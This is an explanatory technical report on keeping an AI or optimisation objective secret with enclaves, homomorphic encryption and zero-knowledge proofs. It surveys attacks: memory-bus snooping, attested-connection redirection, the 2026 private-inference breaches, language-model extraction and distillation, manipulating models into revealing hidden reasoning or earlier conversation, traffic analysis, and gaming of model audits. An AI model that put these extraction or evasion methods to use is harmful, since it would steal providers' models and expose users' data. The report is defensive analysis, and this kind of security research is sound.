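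However, the masks appear to have a serious weakness. The provider knows that the mask is a multiple of (1, 2), so it can cancel the mask by doubling the first number it receives and subtracting the second. This gives 2 × 12 − 20 = 4, the same result as for the original list, 2 × 5 − 6 = 4. The provider has learned a fact about the secret input without knowing the multiplier, 7.

Real models use thousands of numbers per token and many public lists, but Talaria's rules require fewer public lists than there are numbers in each token's list. Some combinations of the numbers are therefore always left unmasked. The provider could compare those combinations with the ones each word in the vocabulary would produce, much as Thomas and colleagues did with shuffled values. The paper's appendix warns against masks confined to a publicly known smaller space, because an attacker can remove them in this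 way, yet the method in its main text seems to produce such masks. As Huang and colleagues describe them, none of the three attacks they tested uses this comparison, so the low recovery rates don't show whether it would work.

Adding more public lists would close the gap but could expose the weights. In the example, sending a second public list such as (0, 1) would return (2, 4), and the two replies would be enough to calculate the whole table. The enclave would then hold enough information to reconstruct the model, and the provider would have to rely on the enclave's software to keep the model from the customer. Talaria already relies on that software to some extent, because a customer who could read the enclave's intermediate values could calculate the weights from them, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

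Talaria would not suit the manufacturer's objective function, because the provider can read all the weights. It is meant for a vendor with a valuable model of its own. Its threat model assumes that both sides are honest-but-curious and excludes physical attacks on the hardware.

### Physical attacks on memory

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before writing it to the memory chips, but many server processors save time by using encryption without fresh randomness. The same value written to the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores 4, then −12, then 4 again at one address, someone watching the connection between the processor and memory sees the first ciphertext again.

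Researchers published three attacks on this kind of memory encryption in the autumn of 2025. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, WireTap from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and TEE.fail from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix. All three attacks require physical access to the server, a device on its memory connection, and control of the operating system.

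| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Technology affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Readable enclave memory on Intel, false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | The key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Secret keys inside enclaves, including Intel's attestation keys |

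SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects individual programs. TEE.fail matters more for new services because it works on DDR5, the current type of server memory, and affects TDX and SEV-SNP. It also undermines the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on attestation from the main processor.

Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than reading one machine's memory. The thief can sign a statement that an approved program is running in an enclave when it is running on an ordinary computer. If the manufacturer's key service accepts the statement, it will send the data key, and the attacker can read the 4 and the −12.

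Intel and AMD replied that their products do not aim to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it did not plan to fix the problem that TEE.fail exploits, and Intel advised customers to use cloud providers with a good reputation for physical security. However, the Confidential Computing Consortium, in its analysis, generally counts basic snooping on a memory connection among the threats the technology should address. A customer who relied on that analysis might expect more protection than the chips provide.

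Intel's advice is reasonable if the manufacturer fears outside hackers or a remote administrator, because neither can easily attach a device to a server in a locked building. But it doesn't help against the cloud operator, which owns the building and can open the servers at any time. For the most sensitive AI models, RAND recommends enclaves with protection against physical attacks, and the affected chips lack that protection.

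### Redirected connections

An attacker can also exploit the way a customer connects to an enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) summarised research on attested TLS led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Attested TLS combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts most internet connections.

In the attack, the manufacturer's computer receives and checks a genuine attestation from an honest enclave, but its encrypted connection ends at a different machine, which the attacker controls. The attacker then receives whatever the manufacturer sends, including its measurements. To do this, the attacker needs a compromised machine and a way to redirect the connection.

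Developers try to prevent this by cryptographically tying the attestation to the connection. The researchers tested seven ways of doing so, and none stopped the attack. SC Media attributes the flaw to a protocol that checks which software is running but not where the server is. SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems.

The internet's main standards body has a working group on attested connections. The group is now using formal verification, which checks a protocol's design mathematically.

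### The failures of November 2026

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which sell private AI services that use enclaves, came under scrutiny in November. Their problems were in software, configuration and key handling, and exploiting them did not require breaking a chip.

The Phala case emerged from a test by the security company Dragos, described in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Over several months, Dragos researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login details for an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone used the details, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. At least three providers showed signs of a leak.

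OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, then removed three of them. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company also removed 125 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer particular models, from its list of services that keep no data. Some of these removals were precautionary. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, but Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that Phala was apparently one of them.

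Phala's *Private Inference* tells customers that their encrypted connections end inside the protected virtual machine and that no program on the host sees readable data. But the server that attackers breached was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attackers also had to get in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the enclave did not protect. Phala has published a detailed incident report, and Miller concludes that the enclave should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Developer Steve Phillips had already reported similar problems with bypass modes in Phala's live service.

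A customer can refuse to connect to a server in bypass mode if the attestation records the mode and the customer's software checks it. A customer who connects through an intermediary such as OpenRouter has to make sure that someone along the way performs this check.

At NEAR AI, the flaw was inside the enclave. The company ran language models with SGLang, a widely used open-source program. Miller explains that NEAR AI had not set a password for some of SGLang's administrative functions, and that a second fault, in the company's own software, let an outsider reach them. Between 6 and 8 November, the attacker used these faults to run code on a server.

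NEAR AI (2026) disclosed that the attacker could have watched customers' requests on 8 November as the server handled them, including requests in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use enclaves. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored private chats or uploaded files. It says it has fixed the vulnerability, replaced the affected credentials and restored the service.

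Attestation would probably not have revealed this attack. The hardware takes the program's fingerprint at launch, and the fingerprint stays the same even if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program. The manufacturer's key service would have verified an approved program on genuine hardware and released the key.

Venice resells access to models that other companies run in enclaves. Its customers encrypt their prompts for the enclave, so Venice should be unable to read them. But the enclave also needs a key to encrypt the answer, and this key travels outside the encrypted part of the message. A researcher known as KTibow found that an insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could replace the customer's key with their own and read the answer. According to Venice's developer documentation, which Miller cites, its server rewrites this part of every message. KTibow also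 warned that an attacker could get the model to repeat the earlier conversation in its answer, which would expose the prompts too.

The design could avoid this particular problem by putting the key for encrypting the answer inside the encrypted message, where Venice can't replace it. Attestation alone doesn't prevent the problem, as at NEAR AI, because the enclave is correctly running the approved program, which encrypts the answer with whatever key it receives.

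These companies publish much of their code. The app company teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. It noted in August that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only one piece of software separated them from outside requests, but it missed the two faults that the attacker combined. Since March, four volunteer reviews of Venice's design, one of them by Miller, had missed what KTibow found. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services, and of no programme that pays people to report flaws in them.

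The sugar plant has an advantage because a program that minimises a quadratic fits on a page, and a reviewer can check every line. The operating system and attestation software beneath it are much larger, so the manufacturer should choose an enclave that contains as little of them as possible and block every connection the optimisation doesn't need.

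## What do answers, message sizes and timing still reveal?

Even when an enclave or FHE program is flawless, encryption hides the manufacturer's objective from people who see only ciphertexts, but not from people who receive the decrypted answers. An observer can also learn something from the size and timing of encrypted messages without reading them.

### Working back from answers

Suppose the vendor chooses the trial settings and the manufacturer sends back the decrypted values. As shown earlier, anyone who knows that the objective has the form ½qx² + cx can work out q = 4 and c = −12 from f(1) = −10 and f(2) = −16. If the objective might also include a constant term, the vendor needs only one more answer, f(0), which equals that constant and is 0 here.

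A linear model with d inputs and an intercept has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover it. Narasimhan demonstrates this with a hospital that holds the decryption key and sends encrypted measurements to a diagnostic laboratory with a secret scoring formula. The hospital first submits zeros for all four measurements, and the score it gets back is the intercept. It then sets one measurement at a time to 1 and subtracts the intercept from each score to get that measurement's weight. These five queries recovered the whole formula to within about 10⁻¹³, although the laboratory did all its arithmetic under FHE. The laboratory could not see that the first query was all zeros, because it was encrypted.

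The count rises faster for quadratics, but not by much. A quadratic in ten settings has 66 coefficients, so 66 suitable answers determine it.

### Learning the outputs without the formula

The functional distribution can leak even if nobody recovers the parameters. If a dashboard shows the vendor the objective's value after each batch of sugar, but not the setting that produced it, the vendor can work out what share of batches scored below −15, −10 or any other threshold.

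The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in all these shares at once. With n independent values, the probability that any share is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). So after 1,000 batches the vendor knows the entire output distribution to within about 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 batches the margin is about 1.4 points.

The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the function is, so a neural network with a billion parameters needs no more samples than the plant's quadratic. However, the values must be independent samples from the plant's normal operation. An optimisation run doesn't produce independent samples, because each setting depends on earlier results.

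If the plant used the settings 0 to 6 equally often, the vendor would learn that the best value is −18 and that only one batch in seven reaches it. This is commercially useful because it shows how much the plant could still improve. But the vendor couldn't tell which setting gives −18, because the same seven values in a different order would produce the same distribution. If it also saw the settings, it could match each one to its value.

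Language model services often report the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that if these probabilities are properly normalised, an observer is uncertain only about the unreported remainder. If the probabilities of five reported tokens add up to 98%, the observer is missing only how the model divides the other 2% among the other tokens.

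### Extracting neural networks

Model extraction means reconstructing a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers. Neural networks are harder to extract than quadratics, but many can be extracted because their neurons use a rule called ReLU. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

A network with one such neuron might compute 5·max(0, 2x − 6). Its output stays at 0 until x = 3, then rises by 10 for every unit of x. An attacker who tries enough inputs can find the bend at 3 and the slope of 10, and build the copy 10·max(0, x − 3). The copy gives the same output as the original for every input, although its parameters differ. In a larger network, each neuron produces its own bends, and the attacker uses them to recover the weights layer by layer.

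Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated this as a codebreaking problem in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They extracted a digit-reading network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's answers differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003. The computing time could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) eliminated that exponential growth and applied its method to an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) identified and overcame limitations that had kept this family of attacks from recovering weights beyond the third hidden layer. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic are now the main limit on attacks that run from start to finish.

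Until this year, attacks on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions in the image, so each recovered set of weights is zero outside a small patch. The patch is as wide as the filter, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the filter moves at each step. The method recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested. For one small network, the complete attack took less than three minutes and about 1.5 million queries, of which about a seventh were used to recover the architecture.

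Universal circuits and padding, which add high overhead, hide a program's structure from a cloud operator who sees only ciphertexts. Their value is limited because someone who receives enough answers may still be able to work out the structure.

These attacks have succeeded on fairly small networks that accept any numbers the attacker chooses. A model of a cooling tank fits that description well, but a language model accepts only whole tokens, so the attacker can't change an input slightly to look for a bend in the output.

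### Extracting language models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a different attack. A language model's last layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the list has two numbers, u and v, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the scores are u, v and u + v. The attacker sees scores such as (2, 3, 5), (4, 1, 5) and (6, 2, 8). The third score is always the sum of the other two, so he can tell that the scores come from only two independent numbers.

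Carlini and colleagues queried real models until each new answer was a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of independent answers gave the length of the internal list of numbers that the last layer turns into token scores. The answers also gave that layer's weights, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The services reported scores for only a few tokens at a time, but they let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could work out the score of every token. Extracting the whole layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For a version of GPT-3.5, the researchers confirmed the length of the list with OpenAI and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000.

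Researchers recovered one layer of a model and saw no obvious way to reach the next. OpenAI and Google later changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

A service's answers can also reveal which model it uses. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on AI services, describes LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. An owner who wants to hide which public model they adapted therefore can't rely on encrypting the weights.

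Competitors can gain a model's abilities without its parameters by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing it, without having to break any encryption.

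### Rounding, noise and query limits

Giving less precise answers is the simplest defence, but a vendor can get around it by testing settings that are further apart. If the manufacturer rounds every value to a whole number, a vendor that tries the settings 2.9, 3 and 3.1 gets −18 each time and sees no curve. But if it tries 0, 3 and 6, it gets 0, −18 and 0, and the usual formula for curvature, (0 + 2 × 18 + 0)/3², gives exactly 4.

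*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) found the same effect in a component of language models. With answers rounded to four decimal places, the attack's score for recovering the directions of the weights rose from 0.33 with small steps to 0.92 with steps thirty times as large. The attacker could query the component directly, which an ordinary service doesn't allow, and the test covered one network, so the paper doesn't conclude that rounding can never work.

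A service can go further and return only a label, such as "acceptable" or "defective". *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) describes an attack that needs only labels, but the practical evidence for such attacks is weaker than for attacks on numerical answers. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) built on existing code for label-only extraction and disclose that several stages read internal values that a real attacker wouldn't have. Even with those values, their copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images, while copies of two very small networks agreed on 99% or more. Returning only labels therefore makes extraction harder, but labels are also of little use to an optimiser.

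Another approach, TraintoDefend, changes how the owner trains a network so that its parameters are harder to extract. Researchers regarded it as the only effective defence against the codebreaking attacks until November, when *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeated it.

Random noise hurts honest users as well as attackers. Suppose the manufacturer adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each value. The three answers at 0, 3 and 6 then give the 4 only to within about 1.4, but the vendor can reduce that uncertainty to 0.14 by repeating each query 100 times and averaging the answers. An honest user who compares the settings 2 and 3 once will pick the worse one 39% of the time.

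Differential privacy gives a rule for choosing how much noise to add, but hiding an objective takes a discouraging amount. Suppose the manufacturer wants f(3) to reveal little about whether c is −12 or −3. The true value is −18 in the first case and 9 in the second, a difference of 27. For a privacy parameter of ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 27, while the objective varies by only 18 across all the settings. Each further answer also adds to the total ε. Differential privacy usually protects single records in the training data, which is less demanding but leaves the trained model open to extraction.

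Narasimhan found a similar conflict when he added noise to an encrypted statistical fit. The optimisation program could tolerate only small amounts of noise, which gave little nominal privacy, and larger amounts made the fit unstable. His privacy figures depend on a placeholder assumption, so they illustrate the conflict but don't measure how severe it is.

The remaining option is to limit the number of answers. A quadratic in ten settings has 66 coefficients, so a limit of 50 answers leaves it partly undetermined, although a rival who guesses that many of the coefficients are zero may still recover it. For the one-variable objective, the limit would have to be two answers, which is too few for any useful search.

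Commercial services also find it hard to enforce limits. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) says that the companies behind Chinese distillation campaigns spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that individual queries look plausible, so a provider has to look for patterns across many of them. This can work. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

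But under FHE a provider sees only how many queries arrive and when, so it can't look for patterns in their content. A vendor that sells access to its own secret model would therefore give up one of its better defences by offering customers FHE. The manufacturer doesn't have this problem as long as only it reads the answers to its own queries.

### How a decrypted result can expose the key

Sharing results can endanger the secret key as well as the function. In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that someone who has both a CKKS ciphertext and its decrypted value may be able to calculate the key.

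In the toy scheme, for example, the ciphertext (579, 554) decrypts to 501, which CKKS would return as 5.01. If the manufacturer reports 5.01 to the cloud operator, the operator knows that 554 − 579·s equals 501 modulo 1000, so 579·s must equal 53 modulo 1000. The only solution is s = 7, the secret key, which decrypts every other ciphertext too. If the manufacturer had reported just 5, the operator would know only that 579·s is close to 54, and several keys would fit.

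In the standard test of encryption, an attacker tries to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. CKKS passes that test, but the attacker never sees a decrypted result. Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter test, which *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) sets out in detail. The attacker may compute on the ciphertexts and request decryptions, but only of results that would be the same whichever message was encrypted. The correct result therefore doesn't reveal which message it was, so an attacker who still succeeds must have learned something from the noise.

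Schemes that round can also fail this test. Suppose the operator has an encryption of 0 with an error of 3. Multiplying the ciphertext by 16 gives a result that still decrypts to 0, but multiplying it by 17 pushes the error past 50, so the result decrypts to 1. Anyone who learns both results can tell that the error was 3, because no other whole number fits. Subtracting that error leaves an exact equation for the key. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) reports that researchers have used leaks of this general kind to recover keys from several mainstream software libraries, and that systems with a split decryption key need protection too.

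The main remedy is to add fresh noise to a result before releasing it, much as a server does to hide its weights from a key holder. *A Critical Look* cites guidelines under which this noise is 2⁶⁴ times as large as the ciphertext's own error. The modulus must grow by about 64 bits to fit this noise, which slows the whole computation.

Software can add less noise if the owner's computation is specified in advance. Adding less is risky, because later attacks succeeded when the operator ran a computation the designer hadn't planned for. In 2024, researchers proposed a framework that checks whether the computation being run matches the planned one. Narasimhan notes that OpenFHE, a widely used library, can add the protective noise but that version 1.5.1 doesn't include the check.

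No amount of added noise stops an operator from replacing the result with a ciphertext of its own. In the toy scheme, it could return (900, 0). The manufacturer computes 0 − 7 × 900 = −6300, which is 700 modulo 1000, and reads the message 7. If it passes this result on, it reveals its key, which is also 7. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) reports an attack of this type on Microsoft's SEAL library that recovered the entire key from one decrypted ciphertext. The paper advises that only the data's owner should learn anything about a decrypted result. The manufacturer can follow that advice by using its recommended settings inside the plant without reporting them to the operator.

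### What encrypted traffic shows

Anyone on the network path between the plant and the cloud can record when messages pass and how large they are. The encryption on most internet connections adds a constant number of bytes to each message, so a longer text produces a longer ciphertext. Chat services send each answer a few words at a time as the model writes it, so an observer sees a long series of message sizes and pauses for a single answer.

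In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this series reveals the topic. They sent 28 language models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure where 100% is perfect. Message sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral's large model, a classifier scored 100% using sizes alone, but none scored above 64% using timing alone.

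McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for 17 models, an observer could pick out 5 to 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. They projected this from data in which questions about money laundering and other questions were almost evenly mixed, so real surveillance might work less well.

They tried three countermeasures and reported results for models that resisted them.

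| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced fixes before the paper came out, while some other providers declined to. McDonald and Bar Or thought random padding probably made the attack too weak to be a practical risk, given the techniques known at the time.

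*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already described a stronger attack, which tries to reconstruct whole conversations. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records which conversations produce which traffic. He then finds the recordings closest to the victim's traffic and has a language model write a conversation that fits. In medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average, despite the padding and grouping in use. Only one of the seven common set-ups examined had full defences.

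Traffic also shows which model is running. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. A classifier correctly identified the model 97.7% of the time and the kind of prompt, out of six, 76.7% of the time. For teams of AI agents, it identified the kind of task, out of ten, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The attacker had examples of every possible answer in advance, which makes identification easier than it would be in practice.

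Another customer can sometimes measure timing without access to the network. Many services store their work on recent prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way. An attacker can submit a guess, and an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text. *Mirage* (2026) defends against this by delaying replies to suspicious requests so that they look like replies to new prompts. It uses a delay that 97% of new prompts don't exceed, because the slowest replies would still stand out if it matched only the average.

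### What a fixed sequence of operations removes

An enclave doesn't remove these signals by itself. It runs ordinary software, which may finish early or reuse stored results depending on the data. Under FHE, the cloud performs the same operations for every input, and a ciphertext of −12 is as long as a ciphertext of 0.

| What an observer could use | Ordinary service or enclave | FHE with a fixed program |
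|---|---|---|
| Size of each message | Depends on the text, unless padded | The same for every value |
| Time per step | Can depend on the data | Independent of the data |
| Stored work shared between customers | Can reveal another customer's prompt | Customers with separate keys have nothing to share |
| Length of an answer | Visible | Visible, unless every run has the same length |
| Who connects, when and how often | Visible | Visible |

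Hiding the length of an answer takes extra time. Bel-0, the encrypted language model, produces about 1.7 tokens a second, and its server can't read them to tell when an answer is complete. If the customer's computer signals the server to stop after 100 tokens, the operator learns the answer's length. Always generating 385 tokens, the most that fits after a full-length prompt, would hide the length, but a 100-token answer would then take almost four minutes instead of one.

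The sugar plant's calculation always has the same length, but its schedule could still reveal information. If the plant normally runs its optimisation on Mondays, an extra run on a Thursday suggests a spoiled batch or a new product. The manufacturer can prevent this by running the program at the same time every day and encrypting dummy numbers when it has nothing to optimise. The operator can't tell a dummy run from a real one, and each takes only a few seconds of computing.

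## Who can check a function that the vendor cannot read?

If the operator can't tell a dummy run from a real one, neither it nor the vendor can tell a sensible objective from a faulty one. Suppose an engineer at the sugar plant enters both parameters with the wrong sign, so that the encrypted objective is −2x² + 12x. The gradient rule becomes x ← 1.4x − 1.2, and the search goes 0, −1.2, −2.88, −5.23, moving further from the best setting at each step. A vendor who could read these numbers would notice the mistake within a few steps, but under FHE the faulty run looks like any other.

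In *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem. When many people train one model together under encryption, it is hard for anyone to tell whether the training has converged or whether one participant's poor data is spoiling the result. They propose keeping the training encrypted but occasionally releasing a copy of the model, with random noise added, for people to inspect. The noise protects individual records but doesn't hide the model, so this wouldn't suit an owner whose secret is the objective.

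### A change of sign

Someone can also write a dangerous objective on purpose. Urbina and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2022. Their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, designs drugs with software that proposes molecules and penalises those it predicts to be toxic. For a talk at an arms control conference, they made the software reward toxicity instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) describes this change as little more than a reversed sign in the objective. The software produced about 40,000 candidate molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The run took less than six hours, and nobody made any of the molecules.

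In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said that the run was no different from the company's ordinary work. A vendor hosting such a run would therefore see a familiar program taking a familiar amount of time. Only the sign in the objective function would reveal the difference, and the vendor could not distinguish an encrypted −1 from an encrypted 1.

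The company was using its own software, with no outside vendor to notice anything, so the demonstration doesn't show that a vendor able to read the objective would have stopped the run. A vendor with full access would also have to look at the objective and understand it. Understanding it is easy when it is a short formula with a minus sign, but much harder when it is the weights of a neural network.

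### Reviewing the objective before encryption

The simplest safeguard is to have an independent reviewer read the objective before the manufacturer encrypts it. The reviewer checks the 4 and the −12, watches the encryption, and signs the resulting ciphertexts. The vendor agrees to run only signed ciphertexts. Anyone can turn an encrypted 4 into an encrypted −4 without a key by multiplying it by −1, but the reviewer's signature would no longer match.

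With an enclave, the reviewer can sign a fingerprint of the objective instead. The program inside decrypts the objective, computes its fingerprint and stops if the reviewer hasn't signed that fingerprint. Attestation assures the vendor that the program does this. The fingerprint has to cover a long random number as well as the parameters. Otherwise the vendor could compute the fingerprint of every likely pair of parameters until it found the one that matched.

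The vendor has to trust the reviewer to check the function competently, and the manufacturer has to trust the reviewer, who can now read the function, to keep it secret. A plant that adjusts its objective every week as energy prices change also needs a new review each time, unless the reviewer approves a range of values in advance.

A review of the function can also miss how people use it. A model that predicts toxicity helps chemists avoid toxic molecules, but the same model would help somebody else find them.

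### A test inside the enclave

Alternatively, a program inside the enclave could check that the objective has a minimum between 0 and 6, then report only "pass" or "fail". No person would read the parameters, but everyone would have to trust the chip and the program.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, piloted a test of this general kind with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot, which simulated a situation where the institute wants to keep its test questions secret and the company wants to do the same with its model. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

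1. Each side put its model or data on its own server, together with an invented version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using only the invented versions.
3. Both sides read the program and the rules on who could receive the result. They could check the enclave's attestation before they signed.
4. The servers sent the real model and questions to an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the program, gave the result to the researcher and shut down.

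The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving the computation, and Trask and colleagues think this part most needs improvement. Participants asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser because they had to deal with so much technical detail.

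The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can agree on a joint test and run it. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because neither the model nor the questions were really secret and nobody tried to steal them. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company might want to hide. A realistic evaluation would use far more questions, a model spread over many GPUs and a longer program for both sides to read.

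Even one-word results reveal something. If the vendor may choose the tests, it can ask whether the first parameter is above 50, then whether it is above 25, and so on. Twenty such answers are enough to single out one number from about a million. The parties should therefore fix the tests beforehand and limit how often they run, although fixed tests find only the faults that their designers thought of.

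### Proving that a hidden function obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner first publishes a commitment to the parameters, which hides their values but prevents the owner from changing them later.

Suppose an inspector has approved the rules for the plant's objective and sees the plant running at a setting of 3. The inspector wants to know whether 3 minimizes the committed objective ½qx² + cx, which is true if c = −3q. The manufacturer can prove this using a type of commitment that anyone can add together or multiply by known numbers.

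1. The manufacturer picks a random mask, say 50, and commits to 50 and to −3 × 50 = −150.
2. The inspector picks a random number, say 7.
3. The manufacturer multiplies each parameter by 7, adds the masks and reveals the sums, which are 50 + 7 × 4 = 78 and −150 + 7 × (−12) = −234.
4. The inspector checks that −234 is −3 times 78. The inspector also does the same sums on the commitments, to make sure that the manufacturer used the committed numbers.

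The inspector learns almost nothing about the 4 from the 78, as long as the mask comes from a wide enough range. If c were really −11, the manufacturer could pass only by guessing the 7 before step 1 and choosing false masks to match it. When the inspector picks from a billion numbers, that guess is right once in a billion attempts.

Other rules need a different technique. The manufacturer can prove that the 4 is positive by proving that it appears in a public table of the numbers from 1 to 100, without revealing where. A drug designer could prove in the same way that a hidden objective penalises toxicity. The vendor would have to supply the toxicity score, and the proof would have to cover every other term in the objective, because another term could outweigh the penalty.

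In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) built PANDA, a system that proves a more complicated property, local robustness. A model is locally robust at an input if small changes to that input don't change its answer. A hospital's risk score, for example, shouldn't change because of a typing error in a patient's symptoms. PANDA encloses each curved function in the network between two straight lines and works out how far the final answer could move. Finding good lines takes a long search, so the owner does the search outside the proof and proves only that the chosen lines fit. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, creating the proof took 5 minutes and checking it took 10 seconds. The checker has to know the network's architecture.

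Each of these proofs covers only inputs close to one particular input. A robust model can still be harmful, since one that reliably recommended something dangerous would pass.

Researchers have proposed similar proofs for language models. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove what score a model with hidden weights achieves on a public set of texts. *NanoZK* (2026) addresses the risk that a provider passes an audit with one model and then serves another. It proves that a particular answer came from the model the provider committed to, without revealing the model to the checker, but it doesn't hide the customer's prompt from the provider. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that proving which model produced an answer slows the model down by several orders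 of magnitude.

A certificate can also be worthless even when the mathematics behind it is sound. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined schemes that certify a hidden model's accuracy, fairness or privacy, and showed that a dishonest provider who knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model that passes and then behaves quite differently. One such model was certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data but was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes the paper reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

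Luck and colleagues' remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of it, so the provider has to commit to the model before seeing the test. An auditor who reveals much of a test set during one audit can't safely use it again, so auditors need a steady supply of new test data, which is expensive in fields such as medicine.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker doesn't have to trust the owner or a chip manufacturer. But somebody still has to write the rule as a formula, and there is no obvious formula for a rule such as "this objective must not help anyone build a weapon". The vendor also needs proof that the ciphertexts in the cloud contain the committed numbers, or the owner could prove one objective safe and run another.

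### Opening the secret together

The manufacturer, the vendor and a regulator could each hold a share of the decryption key and decrypt the objective only under agreed conditions, such as an accident or a court order. This would help investigators afterwards but do little to prevent harm, because somebody would first need a reason for suspicion, and an encrypted objective doesn't provide one. As with any split key, either the manufacturer can block decryption or the others can decrypt without it.

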